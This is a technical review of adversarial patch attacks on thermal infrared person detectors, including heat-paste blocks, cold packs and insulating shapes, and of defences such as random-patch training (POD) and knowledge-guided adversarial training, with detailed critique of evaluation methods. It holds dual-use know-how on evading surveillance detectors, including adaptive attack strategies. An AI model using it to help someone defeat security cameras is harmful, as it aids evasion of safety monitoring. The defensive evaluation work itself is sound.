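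### What plain covering does

Covering part of a person removes evidence the detector would have used, whatever the pattern on the cover. A control patch measures this effect. In the physical bulb test by Zhu and colleagues, which used 1,853 frames of each board, the blank board cut AP by 14.91% and the lit board cut it by 34.48%, so covering alone could account for about 43% of the lit board's effect.

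HOTCOLD Block (HCB), the attack with warming and cooling pastes, was tested with better controls. In *HOTCOLD Block*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) compared the optimised blocks with the same number of randomly placed blocks of the same side length. They tested random placement twice, once letting blocks overlap and once keeping them apart by hand. The second test is fairer because overlapping blocks cover less of the body.

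Strack and colleagues also tested HCB while evaluating a defence based on random patches. On their undefended YOLOv5, HCB cut AP from 0.920 to 0.362, a drop of 0.558. A patch of random noise alone cut AP to 0.644, a drop of 0.276, or about half as much.

| Test | AP lost to the attack | Control | AP lost to the control | Control as a share of the attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bulb pattern, digital | 64.12% | Blank patch | 29.69% | 46% |
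| Bulb pattern, digital | 64.12% | Noise patch | 25.05% | 39% |
| Bulb board, physical | 34.48% | Blank board | 14.91% | 43% |
| HCB, four blocks, side 12% of body height | 51.8 points | Random blocks, may overlap | 11.1 points | 21% |
| HCB, four blocks, side 12% of body height | 51.8 points | Random blocks, kept apart | 20.1 points | 39% |
| HCB, seven blocks, side 16% of body height | 88.9 points | Random blocks, kept apart | 89.1 points | 100% |
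| HCB in the test by Strack and colleagues | 55.8 points | Noise patch | 27.6 points | 49% |

The 49% in the last row is the least reliable figure in the table. Strack and colleagues do not give the size or position of the noise patch, and a patch larger than the HCB blocks would overstate the role of covering. The noise patch also has a texture that no paste could produce. In their matched comparison, Wei and colleagues put the share at 39% for the same attack on the same type of detector, and I would trust that figure more.

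These shares do not divide the causes exactly, because covering and pattern act together and their AP losses do not simply add, but they show how strongly the answer depends on size. With four blocks at 12% of body height, the optimised layout left an AP of 43.0% and the separated random layout 74.7%. With seven blocks at 16%, the optimised layout left 5.9% and the random one 5.7%. Seven filled squares of that size have an area of about 0.18 times the height squared, which is nearly half the box around a person whose width is 40% of their height. With that much covered, the test measures whether a detector can find somebody who is mostly hidden. The two layouts may have tied partly because HCB's optimiser penalises large areas and so may have covered less than the random blocks did.

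A defender should choose a patch size at which the attack strongly affects detection but the control barely does. In a physical test, the control should use the same material as the attack, cut to the same total area and placed at random without overlap. For powered patterns, it is also worth testing a copy that is switched off. The defender should vary the order of the runs because clothing warms up and the background cools during an afternoon of filming.

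### Which people are in the test set

The standard thermal test sets contain mostly easy targets. From the 10,228 images of the FLIR collection, Zhu and colleagues kept the 1,011 that show people taller than 120 pixels. The HCB study and Strack and colleagues' study of POD, a random-patch defence, applied the same minimum height to a later release. At the resolution of the FLIR Tau2, a standing person 1.7 metres tall is shorter than 120 pixels beyond about 11 metres, so results on these images are almost no guide to how well a detector finds a person at 30 metres.

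The filter also leaves few images. The POD test set has 84, with 154 labelled people. If the detector finds 64% of them, sampling error alone gives a 95% margin of nearly eight percentage points either way, and the true margin is wider because some people appear in several similar frames.

When ASR counts only people the detector found with confidence before the attack, a detector can improve its ASR by missing difficult people from the start. Suppose the original detector finds 80 of 100 people and the attack hides 40 of them. The ASR is 50%, and the detector still finds 40 people. A defended detector finds only 60 people before the attack, which hides 15 of them. Its ASR is half as high, at 25%, but it detects only five more people under attack than the original did. Reporting recall over all 100 people, before and after the attack, shows both this small gain and the 20 detections lost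 when there is no attack.

### Thresholds, AP and the spread between runs

Most infrared studies count a person as hidden when the detector's confidence falls below 0.5. Retraining can shift a detector's whole confidence scale, so a threshold of 0.5 may be stricter for one detector than for another. A fairer comparison sets each detector's threshold to give the same false alarm rate on clean images, then keeps it fixed.

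AP does not require choosing a threshold, but it can lead to a very different conclusion from the ASR. When Wei and colleagues attacked DETR, a transformer detector, with HCB, AP fell from 94.2% to 65.1% while the ASR was only 4.5%. DETR still detected almost everyone, so the loss of AP must have come mainly from extra false boxes, or from real people whose scores dropped below those of false alarms.

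AP also depends on who else is in the frame. The physical HCB test used 112 images with 224 labels, about two people per image, but only one person in each image wore the blocks. AP fell to 73.6% on average. It would have stayed near 50% even if the blocks had worked every time, so the drop in AP understates the attack's effect on the wearer.

The third source of trouble is chance in training. Strack and colleagues repeated each experiment five times, which few others in this field report doing. Their undefended YOLOv5 gave these results:

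| Images | Attack | AP, mean of five runs | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLIR | None | 0.920 | 0.006 |
| FLIR | Random noise patch | 0.644 | 0.052 |
| FLIR | HCB | 0.362 | 0.138 |
| FLIR | AdvPatch, with freely chosen pixels | 0.207 | 0.047 |
| CVC-14, one person per image | None | 0.982 | 0.007 |
| CVC-14, one person per image | AIP, the single insulating shape | 0.501 | 0.157 |

The five detectors perform almost identically on clean images but very differently under HCB, where a 95% interval for the mean runs from about 0.19 to 0.53. Moving HCB's result one standard deviation either way changes the share that the noise control can explain from 40% to 66%. A single training run can therefore make a useless defence look good. The 0.430 that Wei and colleagues measured for HCB, also on YOLOv5, lies well within the spread.

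### Whether a digital attack is an upper bound

Strack and colleagues tested only on stored images because they treat digital attacks as the most an attacker can achieve. If this were right, a detector that withstood digital patches would need no physical test.

The best digital attack is sure to be at least as strong as the best physical one only if both face the same people, camera and detector, and the digital attacker can choose any pattern that a physical attacker could build. The optimiser must also find the best pattern, and the pasted patch must change the picture as a real object would. A pasted patch fails this last condition because it does not trigger the camera's automatic gain control. AdvPatch does not meet the condition on patterns either. It optimises the contents of a patch, while HCB optimises the shape and position of several blocks, so AdvPatch cannot produce everything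 HCB can, even though it did more damage in these runs.

Published attacks can be weaker or stronger in physical tests than in digital ones. The bulb board was about half as effective in physical tests, while UPPA, the cold-pack attack, worked better in front of a camera than in stored images. HCB hid 40.4% of targets in stored images, while its physical ASR exceeded 90% at one and two metres and fell to around 34% at the far end of a four-metre range.

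These reversals show that the ASR at a particular gate or fence can be higher than the ASR measured on one set of stored images. They don't show that physical use makes cold packs more effective, because the physical tests were easier in some ways and used different cameras. Hu and colleagues trained their detectors on images from a FLIR Tau2 and filmed the packs with a lower-resolution InfiRay camera. A detector may well be less confident about people in images from an unfamiliar camera, so a smaller drop in confidence would take them below 0.5.

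A paired test would directly measure the gap between simulated and real patterns. The defender films a person without the pattern, pastes the simulated pattern into those frames, then films the same person wearing the real one. The defender should paste the pattern into the raw sensor data, before gain control, so that it affects the rest of the scene. If the two results agree for a few patterns, the defender can reasonably test the others in simulation alone.

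### Attacking the defended detector

An adaptive attack starts after the defence is complete. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, require that the attacker know the defence and be limited only by the threat model. If the defender then changes anything, the attacker gets to attack again.

For a defence that filters the image and also looks for patches, the attacker's problem becomes

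$$\min_{p\in\mathcal{P}}\;\mathbb{E}_{x,t}\big[s_{\text{person}}(g(x_p))+\lambda\,s_{\text{patch}}(x_p)\big],\qquad x_p=A(t(p),x)$$

Here $x_p$ is the picture with the patch in place, $g$ is the filter, $s_{\text{person}}$ is the detector's confidence in the person, and $s_{\text{patch}}$ is the defence's confidence that it has found a patch. The weight $\lambda$ sets how much effort goes into evading the patch finder, and the attacker should try several values. The details depend on the defence:

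| Defence | How to adapt the attack | Common mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining with random or adversarial patches | Optimise new patterns against the new weights, from several starting points | Reusing patches made for the old detector, which tests only transfer |
| A network or extra class that finds patches | Add its patch score to the loss | Trying one value of $\lambda$ |
| A filter for sharp edges or unusual texture | Penalise the feature it looks for; use the real filter for scoring and a smooth approximation for gradients | Leaving the filter out of the optimisation |
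| Restoration with random steps | Average scores and gradients over many random draws | Using one draw, so that noise hides the useful direction |
| A component without usable gradients | Search with queries to the whole system, and keep the pattern similar to its surroundings | Treating a failed gradient attack as proof of safety |
| A certified defence, with a mathematical guarantee | Check whether the threat list exceeds the patch size and number it assumes | Quoting the guarantee outside those limits |

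For infrared detectors, the defender should run each attack twice, once with patterns that can be physically built and once with patterns whose pixels can take any value. The first run estimates the current risk, and the second gives some idea of what better materials might let an attacker do.

Athalye and colleagues also recommend running many attacks and scoring each image by whichever attack did best on it. If one patch hides the first five of ten people and another hides the last five, each has an ASR of 50%, but the combined score is 100%. The combined score is right for an attacker who can choose a patch for each occasion. An attacker with one coat has only one pattern, so the defender should also report the ASR of the best single pattern.

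### Signs that a defence only hides its gradients

A gradient attack can fail because the network is robust, or because the defence makes the gradients useless without removing the weakness. A few comparisons help to distinguish these cases. A gradient attack has more information than a black-box search, so it should do at least as well. Patches optimised on the defended detector should degrade its performance more than patches optimised on another detector. More optimisation steps and larger patches should make the attack more effective, and a patch that covers the whole person should hide them completely. If any of these checks fails, the attack needs fixing before its results can count as evidence that the defence works.

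Random changes should also do less harm than optimised ones of similar strength. Zhao and colleagues attacked infrared detectors with optimised disturbances of at most 8 grey levels out of 255, using ten steps for the main attacks, and separately added random noise with a standard deviation of 6, presumably also in grey levels. On the M³FD images, their undefended YOLOv8 scored between 7.6% and 12.7% under the optimised attacks and 51.7% under noise, as expected. Their best defended YOLOv8 scored at least 67.1% under the optimised attacks but 60.7% under noise, and this reversal is a reason to examine the result closely.

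The two disturbances aren't quite comparable, because noise of that size exceeds 8 levels at about 18% of pixels. The reversal could also mean that training prepared the detector for only one kind of disturbance, or that ten attack steps were too few to find the damaging direction. Clipping the noise at 8 levels and running the attacks for several hundred steps would help decide between these explanations.

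### What broken defences for visible images teach

Defences for colour images have a longer record of failure. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) got around thirteen published defences whose designers had already tried adaptive attacks. No single strategy worked on all thirteen, and they conclude that such attacks cannot be automated. A defender can therefore reasonably start with an off-the-shelf attack package, but somebody still has to study the particular defence to work out how it might fail.

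The broadest comparison of patch defences is *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (Zheng, Sun and colleagues, 2025), which tested eleven defences against thirteen attacks. Adaptive attacks easily bypassed SAC, which segments patches and removes them. Smoother patches evaded LGS, a filter that detects abrupt changes between pixels. Two other filters, which detect strong internal activations or high image entropy, held up better, and their robustness is more convincing because a patch that suppresses those features also loses much of its power.

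PAD, which also segments patches, stayed largely unaffected. Zheng and colleagues attribute this to its large segmentation model, which they say makes gradients hard to optimise. If so, defenders should be more concerned than reassured, because an effective patch may exist that the attack could not find. PAD also took about 32 seconds per image, and in physical tests it sometimes mistook people for patches and removed them.

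Their benchmark supports scoring the protected object instead of the patch finder. NAPGuard located patches most accurately, but NutNet, which was only average at locating them, left the lowest attack success rate. Defenses can also fail on unfamiliar patches. SAC left an AP of 4.17% against a patch type missing from its training data. Retraining it on a more varied collection that still excluded that type raised the AP to 71.29%.

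### Whether infrared studies attacked again

There is little infrared evidence on this point. Strack and colleagues do not state whether they optimised HCB and AdvPatch again for each defended detector. They describe 97 AIP shapes for 97 images, which suggests that they used the same set against every detector. Those shapes may also have been optimised against a different detector, because AIP hid over 90% of targets in its designers' white-box digital test, yet the undefended YOLOv5 kept an AP of 0.501 against it. This is only weak evidence, since AP and attack success rate measure different things. Until someone repeats the test with patterns optimised against each defended detector, the POD results are best read as resistance to existing patches.

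Wei and colleagues retrained YOLOv5 on HCB examples generated during training. They write that they then "perform attacks on the retrained model", which kept an AP of 91.6%. The wording suggests that they searched for new attacks against the new weights, but they don't describe the search settings, and they tried no other attack. Zhao and colleagues generated their disturbances from the detector's own classification and localisation losses, which normally means generating a new attack for every trained detector. However, those attacks spread small changes over the whole image, so a defender can learn little from them about a coat or a cold pack.

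This step takes too little computing time to justify leaving it out. UPPA's whole search scores 550 candidates. Scoring them on the 84 POD test images, with ten random viewing changes per image, takes 462,000 passes through the detector, or about 77 minutes at 100 images per second. A defender could repeat the search for five training runs in a working day.

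## Training with random patches

Strack and colleagues' defence for thermal detectors, patch-based occlusion-aware detection (POD), needs no attack algorithm. They paste meaningless squares into the training images and train the detector to find both the people and the squares. They posted the work in September 2023 and present it as the first study of defences against adversarial patches on infrared detectors. The method relies on the fact that an attacker's materials limit how detailed a physical patch can be. An optimised patch has to be as crude as the training squares, so a detector that has seen many of them may also cope with it.

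### One image through the procedure

For each training image, the software randomly chooses how many patches to add, then chooses a random type, side length, rotation and position for each one. Every position inside the picture is equally likely. The three types are black patches, which set every pixel to zero, inverted patches, which replace each grey value $g$ with $255-g$, and noise patches, which give every pixel its own random value.

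In an example image 640 pixels wide and 512 high, one person appears in a box 60 pixels wide and 150 high. The person's coat has a grey value of 184, and the wall behind it has a value of 70. The software adds two random patches, left unrotated here for simplicity. The first is a 50 by 50 pixel square that inverts the grey values beneath it. It lands on the person's chest, covers 28% of the box, and lowers the value of the coat inside the square to 71, almost the same as the wall. The second is a 40 by 40 pixel square of noise that lands on the wall.

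The picture now has three labels. The person keeps the original box and the class "human", although part of the body is hidden, and each square gets its own box and the class "patch". The detector therefore has to find the person from what remains visible. The square on the wall is useful because, if patches appeared only on people, the network could learn to report a person wherever there was a patch.

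Most randomly placed patches miss the person. In this picture, a square 50 pixels wide touches the person's box in about one draw in twelve, and a square 150 pixels wide does so in about one in three. A defender could easily try placing a larger share of the patches on people, which would give the detector more practice at detecting people with patches on them.

Training weights the two classes differently. Ignoring the other parts of the detector's loss, the weighted classification loss for one labelled object is

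$$L_{\text{cls}} = -\,0.9\,y_{\text{human}}\log p_{\text{human}} \;-\; 0.1\,y_{\text{patch}}\log p_{\text{patch}}$$

Here $y$ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the other, and $p$ is the probability the detector gives each class. If the detector gives the correct class a probability of 0.5, the loss is 0.62 for a person and 0.07 for a patch. Strack and colleagues chose these weights because finding people is the main objective.

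### What the detectors gained

Strack and colleagues started with a YOLOv5 detector pretrained on colour photographs. They trained it for another 100 epochs, or passes through the data, on 1,169 thermal images from the FLIR collection, with 1,810 labelled people in total. They tested it on 84 other images and repeated each experiment five times.

Versions of the paper contain two sets of results, and it isn't clear why the sets differ. Set A below includes the undefended figures already given. Set B, from the same researchers, is a partial check on set A. All figures are AP.

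| Training | HCB, set A | AdvPatch, set A | HCB, set B | AdvPatch, set B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.362 | 0.207 | 0.451 | 0.123 |
| Random patches, no patch class | 0.658 | 0.509 | 0.800 | 0.236 |
| POD, with patch class | 0.764 | 0.790 | 0.802 | 0.746 |

Both sets show a large improvement over ordinary training. In set A, POD recovered about 72% of the AP that the undefended detector lost to HCB, the attack that uses warming and cooling pastes. The gain of 0.402 is far too large to be explained by variation between training runs.

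How much the patch class helps depends on the attack. Against AdvPatch, whose freely chosen pixels nobody can yet reproduce physically in infrared, the class added 0.281 in set A and 0.510 in set B. Against HCB, it added 0.106 in set A but only 0.002 in set B. The case for using the class is therefore strong for finely detailed patches but uncertain for patches an attacker can make today.

The objectness score may explain the difference. A labelled patch counts as an object, so the network must learn to give it high objectness. AdvPatch comes from Thys and colleagues' work on colour photographs, where the most effective version lowered objectness. Training with the patch class would then counter the attack by raising objectness where the patch sits. Comparing the two detectors' objectness scores under attack would test this.

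With POD, AP on clean images rose from 0.920 to 0.936 in set A and from 0.892 to 0.911 in set B. Strack and colleagues presume that the detectors learned more varied features, which also help when no patch is present. The gains are small and every run used the same 84 pictures, so the evidence that POD does no harm on clean images is stronger than the evidence that it helps.

They also argue that HCB has almost no adversarial effect left on a POD detector, because the detector's AP under HCB is close to its AP under random noise. They attribute the remaining errors mainly to the body being covered. But POD's training included noise patches, so noise is an unusually easy control for this detector. Randomly placed HCB blocks would be a fairer control.

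### Which random patches help

Strack and colleagues trained further detectors on each patch type alone and on each combination. AIP, in the last column, is the attack that uses a single insulating shape.

| Patches used in training | Noise patch | AdvPatch | HCB | AIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 0.814 | 0.411 | 0.692 | 0.899 |
| Inverted | 0.793 | 0.780 | 0.786 | 0.924 |
| Noise | 0.819 | 0.775 | 0.729 | 0.926 |
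| Black and inverted | 0.788 | 0.774 | 0.690 | 0.909 |
| Black and noise | 0.806 | 0.790 | 0.669 | 0.892 |
| Inverted and noise | 0.799 | 0.781 | 0.785 | 0.918 |
| All three (default) | 0.808 | 0.790 | 0.764 | 0.913 |

Even training with plain black squares nearly doubled the AP under HCB, from 0.362 to 0.692, and raised it under AIP from 0.501 to 0.899. It helped much less against AdvPatch. Strack and colleagues suggest that training needs patches of varied texture, which black squares lack.

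They recommend using all three types and see no conflict between them, but the HCB column gives some reason to doubt this. The three detectors trained without black patches average 0.767, compared with 0.704 for the four trained with them. The clearest comparison is between noise with inverted patches (0.785) and noise with black patches (0.669), a difference about eight times its standard error. Inverted patches alone also did slightly better than the default, though that difference is well within the spread between runs.

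Surprisingly, black patches help a detector least against cold packs and insulation. A grey value of exactly zero is rare in real thermal images, and a real cold pack usually appears as some darker grey. A network may therefore learn to treat zero as a sign of a pasted patch without learning much about covered people. Inverted patches may work better because they keep the texture of the scene and take many different values. A defender could test this explanation by replacing the black squares with uniform squares of random grey.

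### Random or optimised training patches

A more obvious way to prepare a detector for attacks is to train it on them, but generating new patches throughout training takes many extra passes through the network. *PBCAT* (2025), a study of adversarial training against physical attacks, describes the computation needed to extend earlier patch-based methods to object detection as prohibitive.

Adv-POD, a second method that Strack and colleagues built for comparison, limits computation by generating only seven patches over 100 epochs. It optimises a new patch with AdvPatch at the fifth epoch and every 15 epochs after that, and adds each one to a store. Training then draws patches from the store and pastes them at random sizes and positions, as POD does.

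Adv-POD still took about 105 minutes to train, compared with 25 for POD and 21 for ordinary training. Its results, which are available in full only for set B, do not justify the extra time. Under AdvPatch, POD reached an AP of 0.746 without being trained on that attack, while Adv-POD, which was trained on it, reached 0.711.

The patch class, which helped POD against AdvPatch, seemed to harm Adv-POD. Strack and colleagues think that a detector easily overfits when it learns to find the patches of one strong attack. It would then learn what those particular patches look like and cope less well with others. If this is right, adding the class should leave AP under AdvPatch unchanged or improve it, and reduce AP under other attacks. The set B figures for Adv-POD allow a check:

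| Attack in the test | In Adv-POD's training? | AP without patch class | AP with patch class |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvPatch | Yes | 0.708 ± 0.045 | 0.711 ± 0.046 |
| Noise patch | No | 0.768 ± 0.020 | 0.704 ± 0.047 |
| HCB | No | 0.803 ± 0.027 | 0.697 ± 0.135 |
| AIP | No | 0.876 ± 0.036 | 0.737 ± 0.069 |

The pattern is as predicted, although the HCB result varies too much between runs to be strong evidence. Set A supports the prediction far less. On that set, the class lowered Adv-POD's AP under AIP only from 0.935 to 0.909, and it lowered POD's by almost the same amount, from 0.935 to 0.913. Since the loss also occurs with random patches, it can't come from overfitting to AdvPatch.

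Even if Adv-POD does overfit, optimising the patches may not be the cause. Adv-POD trained on seven patches from one algorithm, while POD trained on a practically unlimited supply of random ones, so the two detectors' training differed in both the number of patches and whether they were optimised. Training POD on a fixed set of seven random patches would separate the two effects. If the patch class then harmed POD as well, lack of variety would be the better explanation, and a larger, more varied set of optimised patches might still beat random ones.

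### The test with insulating shapes

The AIP test used different images. Strack and colleagues selected 97 cropped pictures, each showing one person, from CVC-14, a public collection of street scenes, and labelled them by hand. In set A, AP under attack was 0.501 for the undefended detector and 0.913 for POD. In set B the gain was smaller, from 0.606 to 0.811.

The only thermal images Strack and colleagues name as training data are from FLIR. They describe the CVC-14 pictures as an evaluation set, so the detectors were probably never trained on that collection. The undefended detector still reached an AP of 0.982 on the clean pictures in set A, which suggests that they were easy. This is plausible for crops in which the person takes up much of the frame.

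The test suggests that training on square patches can prepare a detector for other shapes, since POD's training patches are all square and the AIP shapes are irregular. The patch class did not help here. Random patches without it gave 0.935 in set A and 0.831 in set B, both slightly better than POD.

Tightly cropped pictures leave little background in which the detector could raise a false alarm. When false alarms are rare, AP mostly measures whether the detector draws a correct box around the person, even at very low confidence. An operator who uses a fixed confidence threshold could therefore miss considerably more than the 9% of people implied by the AP of 0.913. With only 97 people, that figure also has a sampling error of roughly six percentage points either way.

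### Are infrared patches weaker than believed?

Strack and colleagues conclude that the best infrared patch attacks are less effective than previously believed. For the attacks they tested, there is good evidence that much of the published damage depended on the detector's training. The undefended detectors had been trained on few examples of partly hidden people. A few minutes of extra training on random squares removed most of the damage, even when the squares were so crude that they carried no information about any attack. An attack study that reports results only for ordinarily trained detectors can therefore overstate the risk to operators who add this training.

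The conclusion does not extend to infrared patches in general. The tests covered only people, and most of the results are based on 84 pictures. Every patch was simulated, although some heat patterns have worked better in front of a camera than in stored images.

The most serious gap is that they report no adaptive attack. Two later studies ran one after training on their own attack's patches, and the results differed widely:

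| System | ASR without defence | ASR of the original patch after training | ASR after optimising again |
|---|---|---|---|
| UPPA against YOLOv3 | 86.21% | 28.16% | 36.89% |
| Patch against infrared vision-language models | 94.33% | 15.33% | 78.00% |

The first row comes from Hu and colleagues, who mixed pictures containing their cold-pack pattern with clean ones at a ratio of five to one. The second comes from *Revealing Physical-World Semantic Vulnerabilities* (2026), which attacks systems that interpret thermal images in words. Re-optimising the attack undid most of the protection in those systems, but regained only nine percentage points against YOLOv3. That small rebound could mean that the training fixed the weakness, or that the short swarm search was too weak to find another one.

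We can't assume that either result applies to POD. Its random squares are less specific to one attack than the patches in these two studies, so its protection may be harder to evade. But POD's high AP against old patches doesn't prove that it would withstand new attacks, since the vision-language systems also looked well protected until somebody attacked them again.

Newer attacks also use patterns that POD has not been tested on. Hu and colleagues found that the same cold-pack design had an ASR ten points higher with curved edges than with straight ones. The switchable panel built by Chen and colleagues has 24 separately controlled cells, which allow nearly 17 million on-off patterns, compared with 512 for HCB. POD's success against the irregular AIP shapes suggests that it might also work against the curved packs. To test it against the panel, the defender would need to optimise patterns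 against the POD detector and see how many still work.

No independent replication seems to have appeared by October 2026. *Real-world Adversarial Defense against Patch Attacks based on Diffusion Model* (2024) observed that research on patch defences still dealt mostly with colour images and little with infrared. Hu and colleagues compared adversarial training with an image-repair filter but did not include POD. Strack and colleagues mention accompanying code, though a public copy is hard to find.

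Five POD detectors took about two hours to train, at 25 minutes each. An operator with labelled images from their own camera could repeat the experiment in a day instead of waiting for someone else to replicate it, then optimise new patches against the trained detectors.

### What to do with a patch alarm

With the patch class, the detector also shows the operator boxes around things that look like patches. It is doubtful that the class makes the detector more robust to the patterns attackers can build now, so its practical value depends largely on whether these boxes are useful as alarms. Strack and colleagues show example pictures in which POD correctly marks AdvPatch, HCB and AIP patches, but they do not report how many patches it misses or how often it raises a false alarm.

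Everyday objects could cause many false alarms. A rucksack, riot shield, folded umbrella or cold drink held against the chest forms a compact area whose temperature differs from the body's, as a patch does. The training images may offer some protection, because any bag in them has no patch label, which teaches the detector not to treat it as a patch. The benefit depends on how many bags and shields the 1,169 images contain, and images collected on streets probably lack the riot shields that an operator at a police checkpoint will see.

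When attacks are rare, even a low false alarm rate is a problem. Suppose 200 people a day pass a camera carrying something that covers part of the body, and the detector wrongly flags 5% of these people as wearing a patch. The guard gets ten false alarms a day. If a real attack happens once a year, that is about 3,650 false alarms for every real attack, and the guard will soon stop checking the alarms.

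An alarm should therefore trigger a response that causes little disruption. The software could lower the confidence threshold for people near the patch, for example from 0.5 to 0.2, and keep the normal threshold elsewhere. It could also save the next few seconds of video or show the area to a guard. An automatic lockdown would be a poor choice, partly because anyone could cause one by holding up a cold pack.

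Before relying on such a rule, a defender should film people with bags, shields, umbrellas and reflective clothing, without any attack, and count patch alarms per hour. The defender should also test attack patches that were not used in training and report the share the detector flags at the same threshold. If there are too many false alarms, the first step is to add pictures of these objects to the training set without a patch label. A patch loss weight of 0.1 suits a detector whose main task is finding people, but it may be too low if the patch boxes must also be reliable.

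## Adversarial training on infrared images

Adversarial training replaces the random patches with changes that an attack algorithm optimises against the detector during training. The most detailed infrared study of this approach, by Zhao and colleagues, uses small changes spread over the whole image instead of patches. Their training presumably limits these changes to 8 grey levels per pixel, as their tests do.

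In the street scene used earlier to explain gain control, 8 levels correspond to about 0.8 °C. An attacker can't shift the temperature of every surface in view by a chosen fraction of a degree, so these attacks don't threaten a deployed camera. Researchers hope that a detector that withstands them relies on sturdier features and will therefore also cope with real heat patterns.

### Attacking two losses

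A detector's classification loss $L_{\text{cls}}$ is large when it assigns the wrong class, and its localisation loss $L_{\text{loc}}$ is large when it puts the box in the wrong place. *Towards Adversarially Robust Object Detection* (Zhang and Wang, 2019) treats classification and localisation as separate tasks and trains detectors on attacks against both. Later studies call this method MTD.

For each training picture $x$, the software makes two altered copies. It moves every pixel a small step in the direction that raises one of the losses, and repeats this several times:

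$$x^{(j+1)}=\Pi_r\Big(x^{(j)}+\alpha\,\operatorname{sign}\nabla_x L_{\text{task}}\big(f_\theta(x^{(j)}),y\big)\Big)$$

Here $\alpha$ is the step size, and $\Pi_r$ pulls back any pixel that has moved more than $r$ from its original value. This procedure is projected gradient descent (PGD). With $L_{\text{cls}}$ as the task loss it produces $\tilde{x}_{\text{cls}}$, and with $L_{\text{loc}}$ it produces $\tilde{x}_{\text{loc}}$. Training then keeps the more damaging copy,

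$$\tilde{x}=\arg\max_{x'\in\{\tilde{x}_{\text{cls}},\,\tilde{x}_{\text{loc}}\}}\;\big[L_{\text{cls}}+L_{\text{loc}}\big]\big(f_\theta(x'),y\big)$$

and adjusts the detector's weights using that copy.

It would be simpler to attack the sum of the classification and localisation losses. *Robust and Accurate Object Detection via Adversarial Learning* (2021) tried this with separate normalisation layers for clean and attacked images, and found that it worked about as well as attacking the classification loss alone, or worse. One possible reason is that neither loss has an upper limit, so one can grow until it outweighs the other. *Class-Aware Robust Adversarial Training for Object Detection* (2021) therefore caps each loss.

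SALC (2024) selects the strongest attack from combinations of the tasks and also modifies the detector's architecture. Zhao and colleagues retrained detectors with all of these methods on M³FD, a set of 4,200 thermal street images with six labelled classes.

Having two losses to choose from helped less than the theory suggests. Under an attack that alternates between the losses (the MTD attack), YOLOv8's average precision (AP), averaged over the six classes, was 53.8% after training against localisation attacks alone, 49.6% after training against classification attacks alone, and 55.9% after MTD training. With Faster R-CNN and the transformer detector DINO, this average was less than one point higher after MTD training than after training against classification attacks alone.

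### Ranking classes by their heat

These methods were designed for colour photographs and don't use any properties specific to thermal images. Knowledge-guided adversarial training (KGAT) adds the knowledge that the order of classes from dark to bright often stays the same in thermal images, even though the grey value of a car or a person changes with the weather and the camera's gain control. Zhao and colleagues posted the paper in March 2026 and published the peer-reviewed version in the *International Journal of Computer Vision* in May 2026.

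For each training image, the software averages the grey values inside the labelled boxes of each class, does the same for the background, and ranks the averages. If the background averages 70, the cars 110, the people 160 and the lamps 220, their ranks are 1, 2, 3 and 4. An error can swap the ranks of two classes only if it shifts one average relative to the other by more than the gap between them, which here is 50 grey levels for cars and people.

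The software then ranks the classes again using the boxes that the detector predicts on the attacked image. It keeps low-confidence candidate boxes, because the few boxes left after filtering would give less information about what the detector has learned. If the predicted boxes for people include so much background that their average drops to 105, people and cars swap ranks.

The Spearman correlation measures how well the rankings agree:

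$$\rho = 1-\frac{6\sum_{k=1}^{K} d_k^2}{K(K^2-1)}$$

$K$ is the number of items ranked, and $d_k$ is the difference between the true and predicted rank of item $k$. $\rho$ is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed rankings. In the example, two items are each off by one rank, so the sum is 2 and $\rho = 1-12/60 = 0.8$.

Training cannot improve $\rho$ directly, because a rank changes in jumps and so provides no gradient. KGAT instead uses it to decide how much each image counts:

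$$w^{\rho} = 1-\ln(0.5\,\rho+1)$$

This agreement weight is 0.59 when $\rho = 1$, 1 when $\rho = 0$ and 1.69 when $\rho = -1$. An image whose ranking the detector gets completely backwards therefore counts 2.8 times as much as one whose ranking it gets exactly right. The example image has $\rho = 0.8$ and a weight of 0.66.

### Which rankings to trust

Some pairs of classes keep their order better than others. A bus that has just stopped may be brighter than the people beside it, while one parked overnight may be darker. Zhao and colleagues define the stability of classes $k$ and $l$ as

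$$\varphi_{kl}=\left|\frac{1}{N_{kl}}\sum_{i=1}^{N_{kl}}\operatorname{sgn}\big(R_k^{(i)}-R_l^{(i)}\big)\right|$$

where $N_{kl}$ is the number of images that contain both classes, and $R_k^{(i)}$ is the rank of class $k$ in image $i$. The sign is 1 when $k$ is brighter and −1 when $l$ is. If people are brighter than cars in 90 images out of 100, the stability is $|90-10|/100=0.8$. If each class is brighter half the time, it is zero.

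They derive the same measure from an assumption that grey values follow a bell curve in each class:

$$\phi_{kl}=\left|1-2\Phi\!\left(-\frac{\mu_k-\mu_l}{\sqrt{\sigma_k^2+\sigma_l^2}}\right)\right|$$

Here $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of each class, and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The derivation also wrongly assumes that the two classes vary independently within an image, when the same weather and gain control affect both. This does not cause problems in practice because the training uses the counted version.

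The stability $S$ of a whole image is the average over all pairs of classes in it, and it sets another weight:

$$w^{S}=(0.95+0.1\,S)^{1.1}$$

This stability weight runs only from 0.945 to 1.055. KGAT multiplies each image's ordinary detection loss by both weights, then averages over the batch.

### What YOLOv8 gained and what it cost

The table gives AP on M³FD, in per cent. DAG is another whole-image attack, run for 150 steps, and the blur has a radius of four pixels.

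| Training of YOLOv8 | Clean | MTD attack | DAG attack | Blur |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 81.6 | 11.8 | 11.9 | 57.3 |
| MTD | 65.8 | 55.9 | 56.1 | 41.0 |
| SALC | 71.2 | 61.3 | 60.1 | 43.9 |
| MTD with KGAT | 72.2 | 68.8 | 67.1 | 47.4 |
| SALC with KGAT | 73.9 | 69.9 | 71.2 | 52.4 |

Every kind of adversarial training helped greatly under attack, and KGAT added 8.6 points to SALC's score against the MTD attack. But all the defended detectors did worse than the standard one on clean images. The drop was 15.8 points with MTD, 10.4 with SALC, and 7.7 with SALC and KGAT together. They also did worse on blurred images, and a thermal camera encounters blur much more often than optimised disturbances.

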